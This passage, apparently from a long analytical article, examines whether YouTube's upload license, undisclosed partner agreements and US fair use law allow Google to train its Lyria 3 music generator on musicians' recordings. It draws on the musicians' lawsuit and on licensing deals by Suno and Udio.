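| Magenta RealTime adapted MusicLM's architecture | Documented | Magenta |
| Lyria RealTime uses a MuLan model to interpret prompts | Documented | Caillon and colleagues |
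| Lyria 3 learned from vocal recordings | Inferred, very likely | It sings lyrics |
| Lyria 3 uses MuLan | Inferred | Its place in the Lyria family |
| Google trained Lyria 3 on the MuLan or MusicLM recordings | Inferred | The musicians' allegation that Google reused its data |

The closest documented connection to Lyria 3 is through Lyria RealTime, which is in the same product family. Caillon and colleagues cited the 2022 paper for the MuLan model they used, although Google could have retrained MuLan on different music by then. Lyria RealTime generates tokens, as MusicLM does, whereas Lyria 3 uses latent diffusion. Google also trained Lyria 3 on recordings with text captions, so it did not need MuLan to substitute for them. The model card does not mention MuLan or MusicLM.

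Google could still have trained Lyria 3's new architecture on old recordings, for example by adding captions to the five million MusicLM clips. The musicians allege something similar, that Google stored the copies it made for the first Lyria model and reused them for Lyria 2 and Lyria 3. They allege this "on information and belief", which means that they believe it but do not know it first-hand. The allegation is plausible, because a company that has collected and cleaned a large dataset has little reason to start again. But record companies sued Suno and Udio over their training data in 2024, well before Lyria 3 came out, which gave Google a reason to replace any recordings whose use it would have trouble defending in court.

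## The first ground: YouTube's terms of service

People who upload songs to YouTube keep their copyright but give YouTube a license to use the songs. That license is Google's main defense against the musicians, and the first ground in its rights statement depends on what one sentence of a standard contract permits. YouTube wrote the earliest versions of that sentence to run a video website, and the current US version does not mention AI training.

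### What the uploader grants

YouTube's *Terms of Service* (2023) is the current US version. Whoever provides content grants the license to "YouTube", which the contract defines as Google LLC, the company the musicians sued. The contract defines "Affiliates" as the other companies in the Alphabet group, "now or in the future". YouTube may use uploads in connection with its own business and theirs, though the affiliates do not receive the license directly.

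Google (2026) blurred this distinction in the brief supporting its motion to dismiss, where it wrote that each musician had granted the license to YouTube and its affiliates. The difference probably does not matter, because Google LLC is the contracting party. The license is also transferable and sublicensable, so YouTube can pass its rights to another company.

The license is non-exclusive, so a musician can still license the same song to others. It is also royalty-free, so YouTube does not have to pay the musician for using the song, although it may share advertising income under a separate agreement.

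The clause lets YouTube "use" the content, including by reproducing, distributing, displaying and performing it, and by preparing derivative works (new works based on an existing one, such as remixes). The list is not complete, because the contract defines "include" as "including but not limited to". Training involves reproduction, which is on the list, so Google does not need to show that Lyria 3 is a derivative work of anyone's song.

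The requirement about the purpose of the use is harder for Google to meet. The use must be "in connection with the Service", meaning the YouTube platform and its products and features, or with the business of YouTube, its successors or its affiliates. Lyria 3 is partly connected to the Service because Google put it into the YouTube tool Dream Track, but Google also offers it through Gemini and sells access to companies through its cloud. For Gemini and the cloud, Google has to rely mainly on the word "business".

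If an uploader deletes a video, the license continues for a "commercially reasonable period of time", which the contract does not define. YouTube may also keep server copies of deleted videos, but it may not display, distribute or perform them. That list does not include copying, so Google could argue that it may train on a stored copy. The argument is weak, because permission to keep a file does not obviously include permission to copy it for a new purpose after the license has ended. The question would matter if Google reused old recordings for each new Lyria model, as the musicians allege. The contract does not address models trained on a song before its uploader deleted it.

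### How the wording changed

In July 2006, three months before Google agreed to buy the company, YouTube (2006) tried to reassure users on its blog that it needed the license for ordinary functions, such as letting people embed videos on other websites. At the time, the license covered the YouTube website and the business of YouTube and its successor. It did not mention affiliates, and it ended when the user removed the video.

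The 2008 version that Google quotes in its brief does mention affiliates. The Kernochan Center's *clause 24*, a plain-language guide from Columbia Law School, quotes matching wording. The center wrote that the terms "aren't the best we've seen, but they're not the worst either", and explained that YouTube could copy and change a work and let others do the same.

Google also quotes a 2012 version of the terms, whose wording matches YouTube's *Terms of Service* dated 9 June 2010. The 2010 terms were still on the site in August 2017. The scope of the license in those terms was in doubt when it was new. An attorney writing for Tubefilter (2010), a site about online video, quoted the clause and told video makers that this was "where it gets tricky".

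YouTube rewrote its terms in 2019, and Google takes most of its quotations from that version. The words it quotes also appear in the current terms.

| Version | Permitted purpose | After the uploader removes a video |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2008 | The YouTube website, and the business of YouTube, its successors and affiliates | Not quoted in Google's brief |
| US, dated 2010 (Google's "2012" version) | The Service, and the same businesses | License ends within a commercially reasonable time |
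| US, 2023 (current) | The Service, and the same businesses | License lasts for a commercially reasonable time |
| European Economic Area and Switzerland, 2019 | Operating, promoting and improving the Service | License ends, with exceptions |
| Germany, 2022 | Only operating and improving the Service, as far as necessary | License ends, with exceptions |

Google told the court that the US versions of the terms differ only slightly in phrasing, which is accurate for the license's purpose. It also pointed out that users who accepted older versions had agreed to be bound by later changes. A musician who joined YouTube in 2008 therefore gains little by relying on the original text.

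YouTube's *Updated Terms of Service FAQs* (2019) may help the musicians more. It told users that YouTube was not asking for additional permissions and that there was "no difference in how we're using your content". Google can cite this as evidence that the older license was already as broad as the new one. The musicians can reply that nobody who read it would have expected YouTube to use their songs to build a music generator. But YouTube was describing its practices at the time and did not promise to keep them the same.

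### The narrower European license

Uploaders in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) contract with Google Ireland Limited. Under YouTube's *Terms of Service* (2019) for those countries, the company may use uploads "for the purpose of operating, promoting, and improving the Service". The license does not extend to the business of YouTube's affiliates.

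The German version is narrower still. YouTube's *Terms of Service* (2022) names Google LLC as a recipient of the license, but for the "sole purpose" of operating and improving the Service, and "only to the extent necessary". YouTube may have revised both texts since. The 2019 text also covered the United Kingdom, which was then still in the EU, so a British uploader's position now depends on the terms that replaced it.

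Under the 2019 European wording, Google could argue that training Lyria 3 improved the Service, because YouTube users can make soundtracks with it. That argument would not obviously justify using the same model in Gemini or selling it to advertisers. The German necessity requirement is harder to meet, since YouTube ran for almost two decades without a music generator.

YouTube told Europeans in 2019, as it told Americans, that it was not seeking additional permissions and would not use their content any differently. But the two groups' licenses differed in breadth. In its rights statement, Google referred to "our terms of service" without distinguishing between countries. If the training data includes uploads from European musicians, this ground is weaker for their songs than for Americans' songs.

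### Google's argument

Google's license defense has four steps:

1. The musicians made their songs available on YouTube and, in doing so, accepted its terms of service.
2. Those terms license the use of uploaded songs in connection with Google's business.
3. The training that the musicians allege is a use of that kind.
4. Copyright owners cannot sue a licensee for infringement over a use they have licensed.

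The fourth step is established law, but it protects a licensee only within the limits of the license. A theater with permission to perform a play can still infringe copyright by filming it. So the third step is crucial, and Google barely argued for it. Google gave the license defense about one page of a 30-page brief. It asserted that the license "authorized the conduct alleged in the Complaint" without explaining why training a music generator counts as using a song in connection with YouTube or its business.

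Google has a tactical reason to raise the license early. Complete Music Update, a music business news site, pointed out that if the defense succeeds, Google can train on directly uploaded music without paying independent artists or relying on fair use.

A judge deciding a motion to dismiss normally looks only at the complaint. Google argues that the court can also read YouTube's terms because the musicians referred to them repeatedly, a common request that courts often grant. But to win at this stage, Google needs the clause to cover training clearly. If the judge finds that it has more than one reasonable meaning, he would ordinarily let the case continue so that both sides could present evidence.

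The musicians also accuse Google of extracting voiceprints, and Illinois law requires a specific written release before a company collects such biometric data. Google accepted in a footnote that this claim "falls outside the scope of the license", but argued that federal copyright law blocks it anyway. This concession is based on the Illinois statute, so it does not imply that copying songs for training also needs specific consent.

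### The two earlier cases

Google told the court that judges "routinely" use YouTube's terms to dismiss similar claims, and cited two decisions. Neither concerned AI training.

In *Business Casual v. YouTube*, a company that made history documentaries sued YouTube after the Russian broadcaster RT posted videos containing parts of its work. A federal court in New York dismissed the copyright claims against YouTube in March 2022. According to Google, the court relied on the same license wording and reaffirmed that someone who licenses a work to others cannot sue them for infringement. The decision supports Google's view that the upload license is a defense to a copyright claim. But the dispute was about videos on YouTube itself, the use uploaders most obviously agree to, so the court did not have to decide whether the license covers a separate product.

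*Enhanced Athlete v. Google* is less relevant because it concerned YouTube's power to remove content, which the terms cover separately from the license. A fitness company sued after YouTube removed its channels, and a federal court in California dismissed the case in 2020. In its summary, Google describes the dismissal as "based on YouTube's TOS" but does not say that the license decided the case.

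The Chicago judge may find either decision persuasive but does not have to follow it, because one federal trial court's rulings do not bind another.

### Whether the license covers a competing product

Google's best argument is the plain wording of the license. "Business" is a broad term, and generating music is now part of Google's business. In the next paragraph of YouTube's US terms, uploaders also license their content to other users, who may use it only through features of the Service, such as video playback. YouTube could have put the same limit on its own license, but it did not.

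Other parts of the contract favor the musicians. In a separate clause, uploaders give YouTube the right to make money from their content "on the Service", for example through advertising. YouTube would hardly need that clause if the license already let every Alphabet company use the content for any commercial purpose. The contract also mentions automated systems that analyze uploads, but only to help detect infringement and abuse. Google can answer that YouTube included both clauses to avoid doubt, not to limit the license.

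A very broad reading would also have the strange result that Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Alphabet, could use an independent musician's song in a television advertisement without asking or paying. Google has not claimed such a right, but it needs some principle that allows training and excludes the advertisement. That principle might be that the use must have some connection to the YouTube platform, which would protect Google's work on Dream Track better than its sales of Lyria 3 to other companies.

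California law governs the contract. California courts try to identify what both parties intended when they made it, and can interpret any remaining ambiguity against the party that wrote it. That rule should help the musicians, who could not negotiate the terms. A person who uploaded a song in 2012 presumably expected YouTube to host it, recommend it and show advertisements beside it. In their *Complaint*, the musicians emphasize that Google now hosts their music, sells an AI-generated substitute and controls the recommendations that determine which music people hear.

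But competition alone does not put a use outside a license, because a license can permit a use that harms the person who granted it. YouTube, for example, has always been able to place a musician's video beside a rival's. Lyria 3's competition with uploaders matters mainly as evidence that they would not knowingly have agreed to the training for free.

American courts have reached different results when applying old music licenses to new technology. In *Cohen v. Paramount Pictures* (1988), a federal appeals court held that a license to use a song in a film, and to show the film on television, did not cover videocassettes. In *Boosey & Hawkes v. Disney* (1998), another appeals court held that a 1939 license to use Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* in the film *Fantasia* covered home video. Both courts looked closely at the wording of the license.

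The broad wording of Google's terms makes its position more like Disney's, but training is a bigger change than home video was. A videocassette gave audiences the same film in another format, whereas Google used recordings to train Lyria 3 to make different songs. The clause could reasonably support either side, so Google's license defense looks stronger at trial than as a reason to dismiss the case now.

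### Rights the uploader does not own

Even if the license covers training, uploaders can license only the rights they own or control. Many songs have several owners. A hip-hop track may contain a sample from someone else's record, and a session singer may never have signed over the rights in her performance. A fan who uploads a commercial album without permission has no rights in the music to license.

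YouTube tries to manage this risk by having uploaders promise not to include other people's copyrighted material unless they have permission or the law allows it. In the 2010 text, they also had to be entitled to grant YouTube every right in the license. If an uploader breaks such a promise, YouTube may have a claim against them. But the promise does not bind the real owner, who never made it, and a company can infringe copyright even if it honestly believed it had permission.

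Suppose a singer records her own version of someone else's song. She pays for the session, gets signed agreements from the musicians and uploads the track to her channel. She owns the sound recording, so she can license it to YouTube. If the license covers training, Google may copy her performance for that purpose.

She does not own the composition. In the United States, she can release an audio version of a previously released song without the writer's consent if she follows a legal procedure and pays a set royalty. This lets her distribute her version, but it does not let her authorize Google to train a model on the writer's melody and lyrics. A video needs separate permission for the composition, although many publishers leave covers online and collect the advertising income through Content ID.

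Copying her recording also copies the song, so Google would need a second source of rights to train on the track, either an agreement with the publisher or a legal exception.

The singer may also face a financial risk, because the current terms require uploaders to cover YouTube's costs from certain claims, including any claim that their content "caused damage to a third party". If the songwriter sued Google over training, Google could try to make the singer cover its costs. She could reply that Google's decision to train on the track, not her upload, had caused the claim. The clause was not written with AI training in mind and could be read either way. Nothing suggests that Google has tried to use it like this.

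Bands are a partial exception because, under US law, one co-owner of a jointly owned work can usually grant a non-exclusive license without the others' consent. So if a drummer who co-owns a recording uploads it, the license may cover the whole recording. The drummer still could not license a sample or composition owned by someone outside the band.

### Music that a distributor delivered

Many musicians pay a distributor to send their recordings to Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube and other services, rather than uploading songs to YouTube themselves. YouTube can then create a page for each track, showing the cover art. The distributor's contract with YouTube would normally govern that delivery, rather than the terms that ordinary uploaders accept.

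The musicians suing Google may not all have uploaded their music to YouTube themselves. According to their *Complaint*, the Chicago band Directrix used the distributor EmuBands. The complaint's list of platforms that carry the work of Michael Mell, an Atlanta producer, does not include YouTube. Google nevertheless wrote in its brief that the plaintiffs had "uploaded the underlying audio files directly".

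Google cited the complaint for this, including a passage in which the musicians said they had made their songs "commercially available on YouTube". But that description also fits songs delivered by a distributor. A musician's having accepted YouTube's terms, for example to open a channel, is not enough either, because the license covers only content that the person provides to the Service. Google could argue that a distributor acts on the musician's behalf, but then the distributor's contract would be the obvious place to look for the terms.

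Complete Music Update noted that many independent artists have a distributor send their recordings to YouTube's music app and Content ID, and also upload music videos to their own channels. The standard terms apply to those videos. If the distributor's contract prohibited AI training, Google might still claim a right to train on the same recording because the artist had also uploaded it. The success of that claim would depend on the two contracts and whether one overrides the other. The publication presumed that negotiated contracts give Google less freedom than the standard terms, but it did not cite any of those contracts.

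The source of Google's copies could also matter. The musicians allege that Google trained on music from Content ID's infrastructure, which they say holds more than 50 million reference files. If it did, Google would need to show that the agreements covering those files allowed training, or that the upload license applied to the same recordings.

The court may not resolve these questions soon. Google has separately asked it to dismiss Mell's and Directrix's copyright claims because their works were not registered for copyright when the case began. If the judge agrees, he could dismiss those claims without deciding which contract governed the music.

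### Whether uploaders can refuse

Since December 2024, YouTube has let creators decide whether other companies may train AI models on their videos. The setting is off by default. Creators who turn it on can allow all third-party companies or choose some from a list. YouTube also requires permission from any other rightsholders, who may include the owners of music that Content ID has found in the video.

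With that requirement, YouTube recognizes that an uploader's consent may not be enough to permit training on a video. If a singer turned the setting on for her cover song but a publisher also held rights in it, her choice alone would not make the video available for training. The same problem exists when Google trains its own model, even though Google relies on a different permission.

The setting does not apply to Google's own training, and TheWrap reported in 2025 that creators could not opt out of that training. When they upload a video, creators can choose YouTube's standard license, which is the default, or a Creative Commons license, which gives other people more freedom to reuse the video. Neither license lets them keep the video on YouTube while refusing Google permission to train on it.

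A creator who objects can stop uploading or delete existing videos, but would lose their audience and income on YouTube. Deletion should eventually end the license for new uses. It would not remove music that a distributor had delivered or copies that other people had uploaded, which the creator would have to deal with separately.

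## The second ground: agreements with labels, publishers and distributors

Google has cited "partner agreements" each time it has published the rights statement, but it has never said who the partners are or what they agreed to. No known public agreement licenses music for training Lyria 3. The deals Google has announced with the music industry concern artists' voices or the use of its tools. Most of the evidence about training comes from unnamed sources.

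### What a music contract with YouTube covers

A record label that signs a contract with YouTube normally allows it to stream the label's recordings in return for a share of advertising and subscription income. YouTube paid the music industry more than $8 billion in the twelve months to June 2025, according to the musicians' *Complaint*, which cites YouTube's own figures. Labels usually agree to terms for Content ID as well. A participant must have exclusive rights in the music it submits, and supplies each recording in full, along with the title, artist and label.

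Complete, labeled recordings would make excellent training material, and the musicians allege that Google trained on them. But permission to stream a recording does not by itself include permission to train on it, because copyright owners can license each use separately. Music companies earn much of their income from such licenses.

A YouTube contract could still permit training explicitly, which is more likely if the parties signed or renewed it after AI music generators became popular. It could also contain a general clause, such as one that lets YouTube use recordings to improve its services, though the two sides could disagree about whether a music generator is such an improvement. Google might point out that labels already let its software analyze their recordings for Content ID. A label could answer that it agreed to that analysis so YouTube could find copies of its music, whereas a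 music generator makes new tracks that compete with its music.

### Which copyright each partner can license

Even an agreement that clearly permits training covers only the rights that the partner controls, and these differ by type of company:

| Partner | What it usually controls | What its permission would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Record label | Sound recordings by its artists | The compositions |
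| Music publisher | Compositions by its songwriters | The recordings |
| Distributor | Often no copyright, only authority from artists and small labels to deliver and license recordings | The compositions, and whether its authority extends to training |
| Collecting society | Certain rights in its members' compositions, often the right to perform them in public | Usually the recordings, and in some countries the right to copy the compositions |

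Google would therefore often need two agreements to train on one pop song, although some companies can license both copyrights because they run a label and a publisher. Warner Music Group's deal with the music generator Udio covers both its label and its publisher, according to North State Journal's *Sony, Warner, Universal sign AI music licensing deals with startup Klay* (2025). Udio and Klay, another AI music company, have also signed agreements with the National Music Publishers' Association, an American trade body.

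A label may also owe payment or credit to the musicians who played on its recordings. Interspace Music's *NMPA Inks AI Licensing Deals with Udio and Klay* reports that the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Universal Music Group and Warner, alleging that the companies provided licensed recordings to Suno and Udio without paying or crediting the performers. If Google has similar agreements with labels, a session musician could raise the same complaint, even if the label had the right to sign the agreement.

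### YouTube's AI principles and Dream Track

Google's public record on AI and music companies begins on 21 August 2023, when YouTube published three principles for AI in music. It also launched the YouTube Music AI Incubator, a program in which musicians would help develop and test its tools. According to the press release, reproduced in The Trichordist's *Universal and YouTube Announce AI Music Principles Consistent with Human Artistry Campaign* (2023), the incubator would start with artists, songwriters and producers from Universal. They included Anitta, Max Richter, Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA and the estate of Frank Sinatra.

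Complete Music Update's *YouTube sets out three principles for the development of AI music* summarized the principles. YouTube would collaborate with the music industry rather than create tools that could compete with it, seek to protect musicians and their business partners, and use AI against problems that AI creates, such as spam. These are statements of YouTube's intentions. The summary includes no promise to get permission before training, and the principles would be hard to enforce in any case. The first principle also fits poorly with Lyria 3 Pro, which companies can use instead of licensing a musician's track.

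In its Lyria 3 Pro announcement, Google wrote that it had worked "in close partnership with the industry" and that insights from musicians had helped shape Lyria 3. Those insights came through its Music AI Sandbox, a set of experimental tools. Musicians who test a tool are not licensing their recordings for its training, let alone their label's whole catalogue. Google describes feedback in this passage and does not say that the musicians or their labels supplied training data.

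Dream Track, which YouTube announced in November 2023 and which used the first Lyria model, did involve permission from particular artists. According to YouTube's *An early look at the possibilities as we experiment with AI*, a small group of American creators could type an idea, choose one of nine artists, and get a soundtrack of up to 30 seconds in an AI-generated version of that artist's voice. The artists included Charli XCX, John Legend, Sia and T-Pain. Google DeepMind (2023) said that the tool also used their musical style, and that each had "partnered with us". Lyor Cohen, YouTube's head of music, told artists that the labels and distributors representing the participants would be able to request removals.

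All of these are company statements, and they concern voices and finished tracks. YouTube's announcement did not describe Lyria's training data. Tubefilter, summarizing a Billboard report, said YouTube had obtained "one-off licenses" before the launch. Those licenses may have allowed some training, since Lyria could hardly have imitated Charlie Puth without training on recordings of him. But nine artists' songs could supply only a small part of the data for a general music model, and "one-off" suggests permission for a single experiment. Google also says that Lyria 3 does not mimic artists, so permission to clone nine voices would be of little use for that model.

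### The report that Google trained first and asked later

Billboard's January 2024 report is the most direct evidence that Google used major-label music for Lyria. RightsTech's *Google Trained Its AI on Copyrighted Music, Sources Say* (2024) quotes the report's central claim, that Google trained on a large set of music "including copyrighted major-label recordings" and then showed the model to rightsholders "rather than asking permission first". Billboard relied on four unnamed sources, whom the musicians' *Complaint* describes as independent of one another and with direct knowledge of negotiations with labels.

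A YouTube spokesperson told Billboard that the company was committed to working with its partners to develop AI in a way that would reward participants. In the statement, as Tubefilter quoted it, YouTube neither confirmed nor denied that it had trained on the recordings without permission.

The report has four sources, which makes it fairly strong evidence about the first Lyria. But the sources knew about the negotiations, so they may have been on the labels' side and had an interest in making Google look bad. They may also have known about the training only from what Google told the labels. The report came out two years before Lyria 3, and Google could have signed licenses or replaced the data in that time.

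Ed Newton-Rex runs Fairly Trained, which certifies AI companies for how they obtain their data. In *Google was once at the vanguard of ethical AI music development*, he argued that the order of events mattered. He quoted Billboard's sources as saying that negotiating was harder because YouTube "had already taken what it wanted". He also argued that by announcing and demonstrating the model, Google had put pressure on labels not to refuse, because a refusal would deny the public something Google had already promised. He did credit Google with some effort to get licenses before releasing Lyria widely. Newton-Rex has an interest in the matter, because his organization certifies Google's competitors.

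He also asked whether Google had retrained the model without the music of rightsholders who refused permission. The answer would affect whether later agreements could cover all the music the model was trained on. A label that signs an agreement after training can permit future use and give up its claims over past copying. But if another label refuses, its recordings have still influenced the model, and the usual remedy is to train a new one without them. Google has not said whether it did this between the first Lyria and Lyria 3.

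### Licensing talks and Orca

In June 2024, The Irish Times' *YouTube seeks record label deals for new AI music tools* reported that YouTube was offering labels upfront payments to license songs for AI tools that cloned popular artists' music. OODA Loop's *YouTube in talks with record labels over AI music deal* identifies the labels as Sony, Warner and Universal. Unnamed people said YouTube wanted to sign up "dozens" of artists for a new song generator that year. YouTube confirmed only that it was talking to labels about "other experiments" and said it did not plan to expand Dream Track.

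These talks reportedly covered training as well as artists' voices. The Irish Times wrote that YouTube needed the labels' content "to legally train AI song generators". YouTube would have had less reason to offer the labels money for training if its existing contracts had clearly allowed it. This suggests that the contracts did not clearly allow it in mid-2024, at least for the three largest record companies. However, the quoted wording is the newspaper's, not Google's, and Google may also have wanted to pay for something extra, such as the use of singers' voices. Fox Business' *Google negotiating with Universal Music Group on AI 'deepfake' tool* relayed an earlier report of talks between Google and Universal, which were also about voices and raised the possibility that artists could opt in and receive royalties.

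In November 2024, Business Insider reported on Orca, a music tool that Google DeepMind and YouTube had built and then shelved. The headline, which the musicians cite in their *Complaint*, called the tool "mind-blowing" and said it had "hit a copyright snag". The musicians allege that Google abandoned Orca because of copyright and legal concerns and then went ahead with Lyria 3 anyway. They allege this "on information and belief", and they rely on press reporting, not a statement by Google.

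If the report is right, lawyers or executives at Google took the copyright risk of a music model seriously enough to stop a promising product. The problem could have been Orca's training data, its output or its imitation of artists. Google may since have become more willing to take the risk, as the musicians suggest, or it may have trained Lyria 3 on different music so that it could release the model.

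By the autumn of 2025, Universal and Warner were reportedly close to signing several AI licenses. Robert Hart of The Verge, citing the Financial Times, wrote that they were in talks with Google, Spotify and start-ups such as Klay, ElevenLabs and Stability AI. The talks covered, among other things, how labels would license songs for training. Both companies then announced agreements with start-ups, but neither is publicly known to have licensed music to Google for training.

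Universal announced a new agreement with YouTube on its earnings call for the third quarter of 2025. 李 (2026), in *环球音乐、Udio和解后,AI音乐的终局是什么?*, a Chinese article about AI music licensing, describes it as Universal's third "Streaming 2.0" deal, after those with Spotify and Amazon. It is a partner agreement in the ordinary sense, and Universal signed it when AI was already a central issue for record companies. But neither its name nor its existence shows whether it allows or forbids Google to train Lyria on Universal's music, or leaves the question for another contract.

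YouTube's latest announcement about AI and music, published on 4 December 2026, deals with finished tracks. In *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, Diab (2026) wrote that YouTube would scan for AI-generated imitations of participating artists' singing voices and let the artists decide whether to request removal. YouTube would also exclude fully AI-generated tracks from its music subscription payouts. A Universal executive praised both changes. They may protect musicians' income, but a singer can benefit from them without having agreed to let Google train on her recordings.

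### The partnership with Believe

The clearest example of a Google music partnership in 2026 is its May agreement with the distributor Believe and its service TuneCore. Under it, Believe offers its artists Google's songwriting tool, Flow Music. Forsgren wrote that Believe and TuneCore would choose a group of artists to meet Google's product team every week, and that Google claims no ownership of original content made with the tool. He did not say that Believe had licensed any recordings for training.

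Believe's agreement with Suno, announced four months later, does cover training. The two companies said that music from participating Believe and TuneCore artists and labels would be "included in the new music models", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with Believe* (2026). Artists who consent will be paid. Believe's May announcement with Google covered only the use of a tool. The most likely explanation is that the May agreement did not include a training license, though Believe could have granted Google one privately.

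Believe's policy on unlicensed AI platforms is one reason to think that it was comfortable with how Google obtained its data. On 30 April, six days before the Google announcement, Believe said that it was automatically blocking tracks made on such platforms, which it called "pirate studios" and among which it then counted Suno. Music Business Worldwide's *Believe partners with Google to offer AI music creation tool Flow Music* presented the partnership as complementing this policy, an investment in AI that Believe considered good for artists. Believe would be unlikely to recommend Flow Music to its artists if it saw Google as it saw Suno.

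Still, when Believe announced the blocking policy, it named ElevenLabs and Udio, but not Google, as AI companies it had licensed. Believe may have seen a confidential explanation of Lyria's data, or accepted the public one. It also depends on YouTube for some of its income, so accusing Google of piracy would be awkward.

### ProducerAI's earlier model

Flow Music began outside Google, and its earlier data raises a separate question. Seth Forsgren and Hayk Martiros started it as Riffusion, an open-source hobby project that became popular online in December 2022. Their company raised $4 million in October 2023 and took on the pop duo The Chainsmokers as advisers. In July 2025 it launched the platform that became ProducerAI, which at first used the company's own AI model, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Google acquires AI music platform*.

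No public account of the recordings used to train that model is known. When Google announced the purchase on 24 February 2026, the service was already running on a preview version of Lyria 3. It later moved to Lyria 3 Pro and, in July, to Lyria 3.5. Flow Music now runs on Google's models, so the start-up's training data affects current users only if Google reused it.

Google released the first Lyria 3 six days before it announced the deal, so it could not have trained that model on data acquired through the purchase. It could have used the data for Lyria 3 Pro or Lyria 3.5, but nothing suggests that it did. Buying the start-up would not have given Google any permission to train on recordings that the start-up itself lacked, and Google would have to check whether any permission the start-up did have passed to a new owner.

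### What Udio and Suno have disclosed

Udio and Suno have said more about their licenses than Google has, largely because Universal, Warner and Sony sued both companies in 2024. According to the musicians' *Complaint*, four of the core contributors to Google's first Lyria model left to found Udio.

Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. Udio agreed to dismantle its existing system and build a new one using only licensed music, the musicians say. Under the agreement, Udio also blocked users from downloading their own AI-generated tracks, and many of them left, WBUR (2026) reported. Such a limit makes it harder for generated songs to compete with human musicians on streaming services, so it protects a label in a way that payment alone would not.

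Udio settled with Warner the following month, and the two planned a service for 2026 in which users could remix songs by established artists. They gave no financial details. Udio has also signed an agreement with Merlin, which negotiates licenses for independent labels. Sony has not settled, and it filed another lawsuit on 20 July 2026 that names more than 30,000 recordings, Music Business Worldwide reported.

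Suno's November 2025 deal with Warner shows how a license can set separate terms for training and for the use of an artist's identity. According to the law firm CMS, the reported terms allow Suno to train future models on licensed Warner content, and allow users to generate music with the voices, names, likenesses and compositions of Warner artists who choose to participate. The agreement also introduced paid downloads. In September 2026, Suno capped downloads at 20 songs a month for Pro subscribers and 60 for Premier subscribers, with no cap for users of its Suno Studio production software.

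On 9 September, Suno released its v6 models and said it would retire all of its earlier ones the same day. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026) quotes Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, as saying the company trained v6 "entirely from scratch". He said the data included music licensed from Suno's partners, who also include Believe and BMG, but no music from Universal or Sony. He also mentioned user data, which Suno said meant information about which of two generated songs a user preferred, not audio that users had uploaded.

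Suno has said far more about v6 than Google has about Lyria 3. Warner artists can learn that Warner is a partner, Sony artists can learn that Suno says v6 did not use Sony's data, and both companies can contradict Suno if it is wrong. But Suno's account leaves out how many artists agreed to take part, how much music each partner supplied and what anyone earns. Robert Kyncl, Warner's chief executive, told Axios that the deal was the start of a new and growing source of income for artists and songwriters (*Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters*, 2026). This is a forecast, and Kyncl has a reason to promote the deal.

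The new licenses also do not make Suno's earlier training lawful. BMG's agreement settled Suno's past use of BMG's recordings and songs, but Universal and Sony were still suing over the old models in September. Suno admitted in that case that it had obtained audio from YouTube for training.

Other companies have announced training licenses without first being in court. In November 2025, Klay signed agreements with all three major record companies to train on their catalogues, according to Semafor's *Major music studios strike licensing deals with AI firms* (2025). In September, ElevenLabs (2026) announced a multi-year license with Universal for a platform in development that will use licensed music from participating artists.

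Google could use a similar announcement to reassure the businesses that buy Lyria 3, and a label could use it to tell its artists that they would be paid. Google's silence is therefore some evidence that it has no broad training license with a major label. The evidence is limited, because music contracts are usually confidential and Google has had no lawsuit with a major label over Lyria to settle publicly. The labels might not have sued because they gave permission privately, because they prefer not to sue a company that pays the industry billions of dollars a year, or because they are waiting for the courts to decide their cases against Suno and Udio.

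## The third ground: copyright law

The "applicable law" in Google's rights statement most naturally refers to copyright exceptions that let a developer copy a song even if its owner objects. They would matter most for recordings that no uploader or partner had the authority to license.

Copyright exceptions differ between countries, and which ones a developer can use usually depends on where it makes its copies. Google has not said where it trained Lyria 3, but the most likely place is the United States, where the main exception is fair use. In March 2025 Google told the White House that fair use and text-and-data-mining exceptions had been critical to AI development, so it evidently thinks developers can rely on both.

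### The four fair use factors

US courts weigh four factors together, without a formula. The first is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. A use does better on this factor if it is transformative, meaning that it adds something new or serves a different purpose. A developer can argue that copying recordings to find statistical patterns in them serves a different purpose from listening to them for pleasure. Musicians can answer that the finished model makes songs for people to enjoy in the same way. The Supreme Court strengthened the musicians' argument in *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), when it held that licensing an Andy Warhol portrait of Prince to a magazine served much the same purpose as the photograph it was based on.

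The second factor is the nature of the work. It favors musicians because songs are highly creative, but it rarely decides a case.

The third factor is the amount copied, which for a music generator is usually the whole song. Suno trained on millions of complete recordings because excerpts could not show how a song develops over several minutes, according to the Munich regional court's judgment against the company (LG München I, 2026). Complete copying does not rule out fair use. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Google could scan millions of whole books for Google Books, since users could search the text but see only short snippets.

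The fourth factor is the effect on the market for the original. A music generator might reproduce a particular song, so that people play the copy instead. It might also produce so many new songs that they crowd out existing ones without copying any of them, which is called market dilution. A developer that trains without paying also deprives musicians of possible license fees. Judges and officials agree that the first kind of harm counts but disagree about dilution and lost fees.

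US law also protects recordings less than compositions in one respect. The copyright in a recording does not stop anyone from making a new recording that merely imitates its sound. A label therefore has difficulty suing over a generated track that sounds like its singer, which gives it more reason to focus on the copies the developer made for training.

### The Copyright Office report and the rulings on books

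In May 2025 the US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, released a pre-publication version of its report on AI training, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*. It concluded that only some training would be fair use. In one example, the office reasoned that training a music generator on recordings aims at the same market and the same desire for entertainment as the recordings themselves. It said that training a model to remove distortion from recordings would be more transformative.

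The office accepted that dilution could count as harm, as could lost license fees where a market for training licenses exists or is likely to develop. It also thought that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh against a developer but not decide the case on its own. Courts do not have to follow the report, but Lyria 3 Pro closely matches its less favorable example.

The following month, two federal judges in Northern California ruled on the training of language models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic had made fair use of authors' books when it trained the models behind its chatbot, Claude. He considered the training highly transformative, and the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books. He also allowed Anthropic to scan print books it had bought. But he held that downloading more than seven million pirated books to build a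 permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

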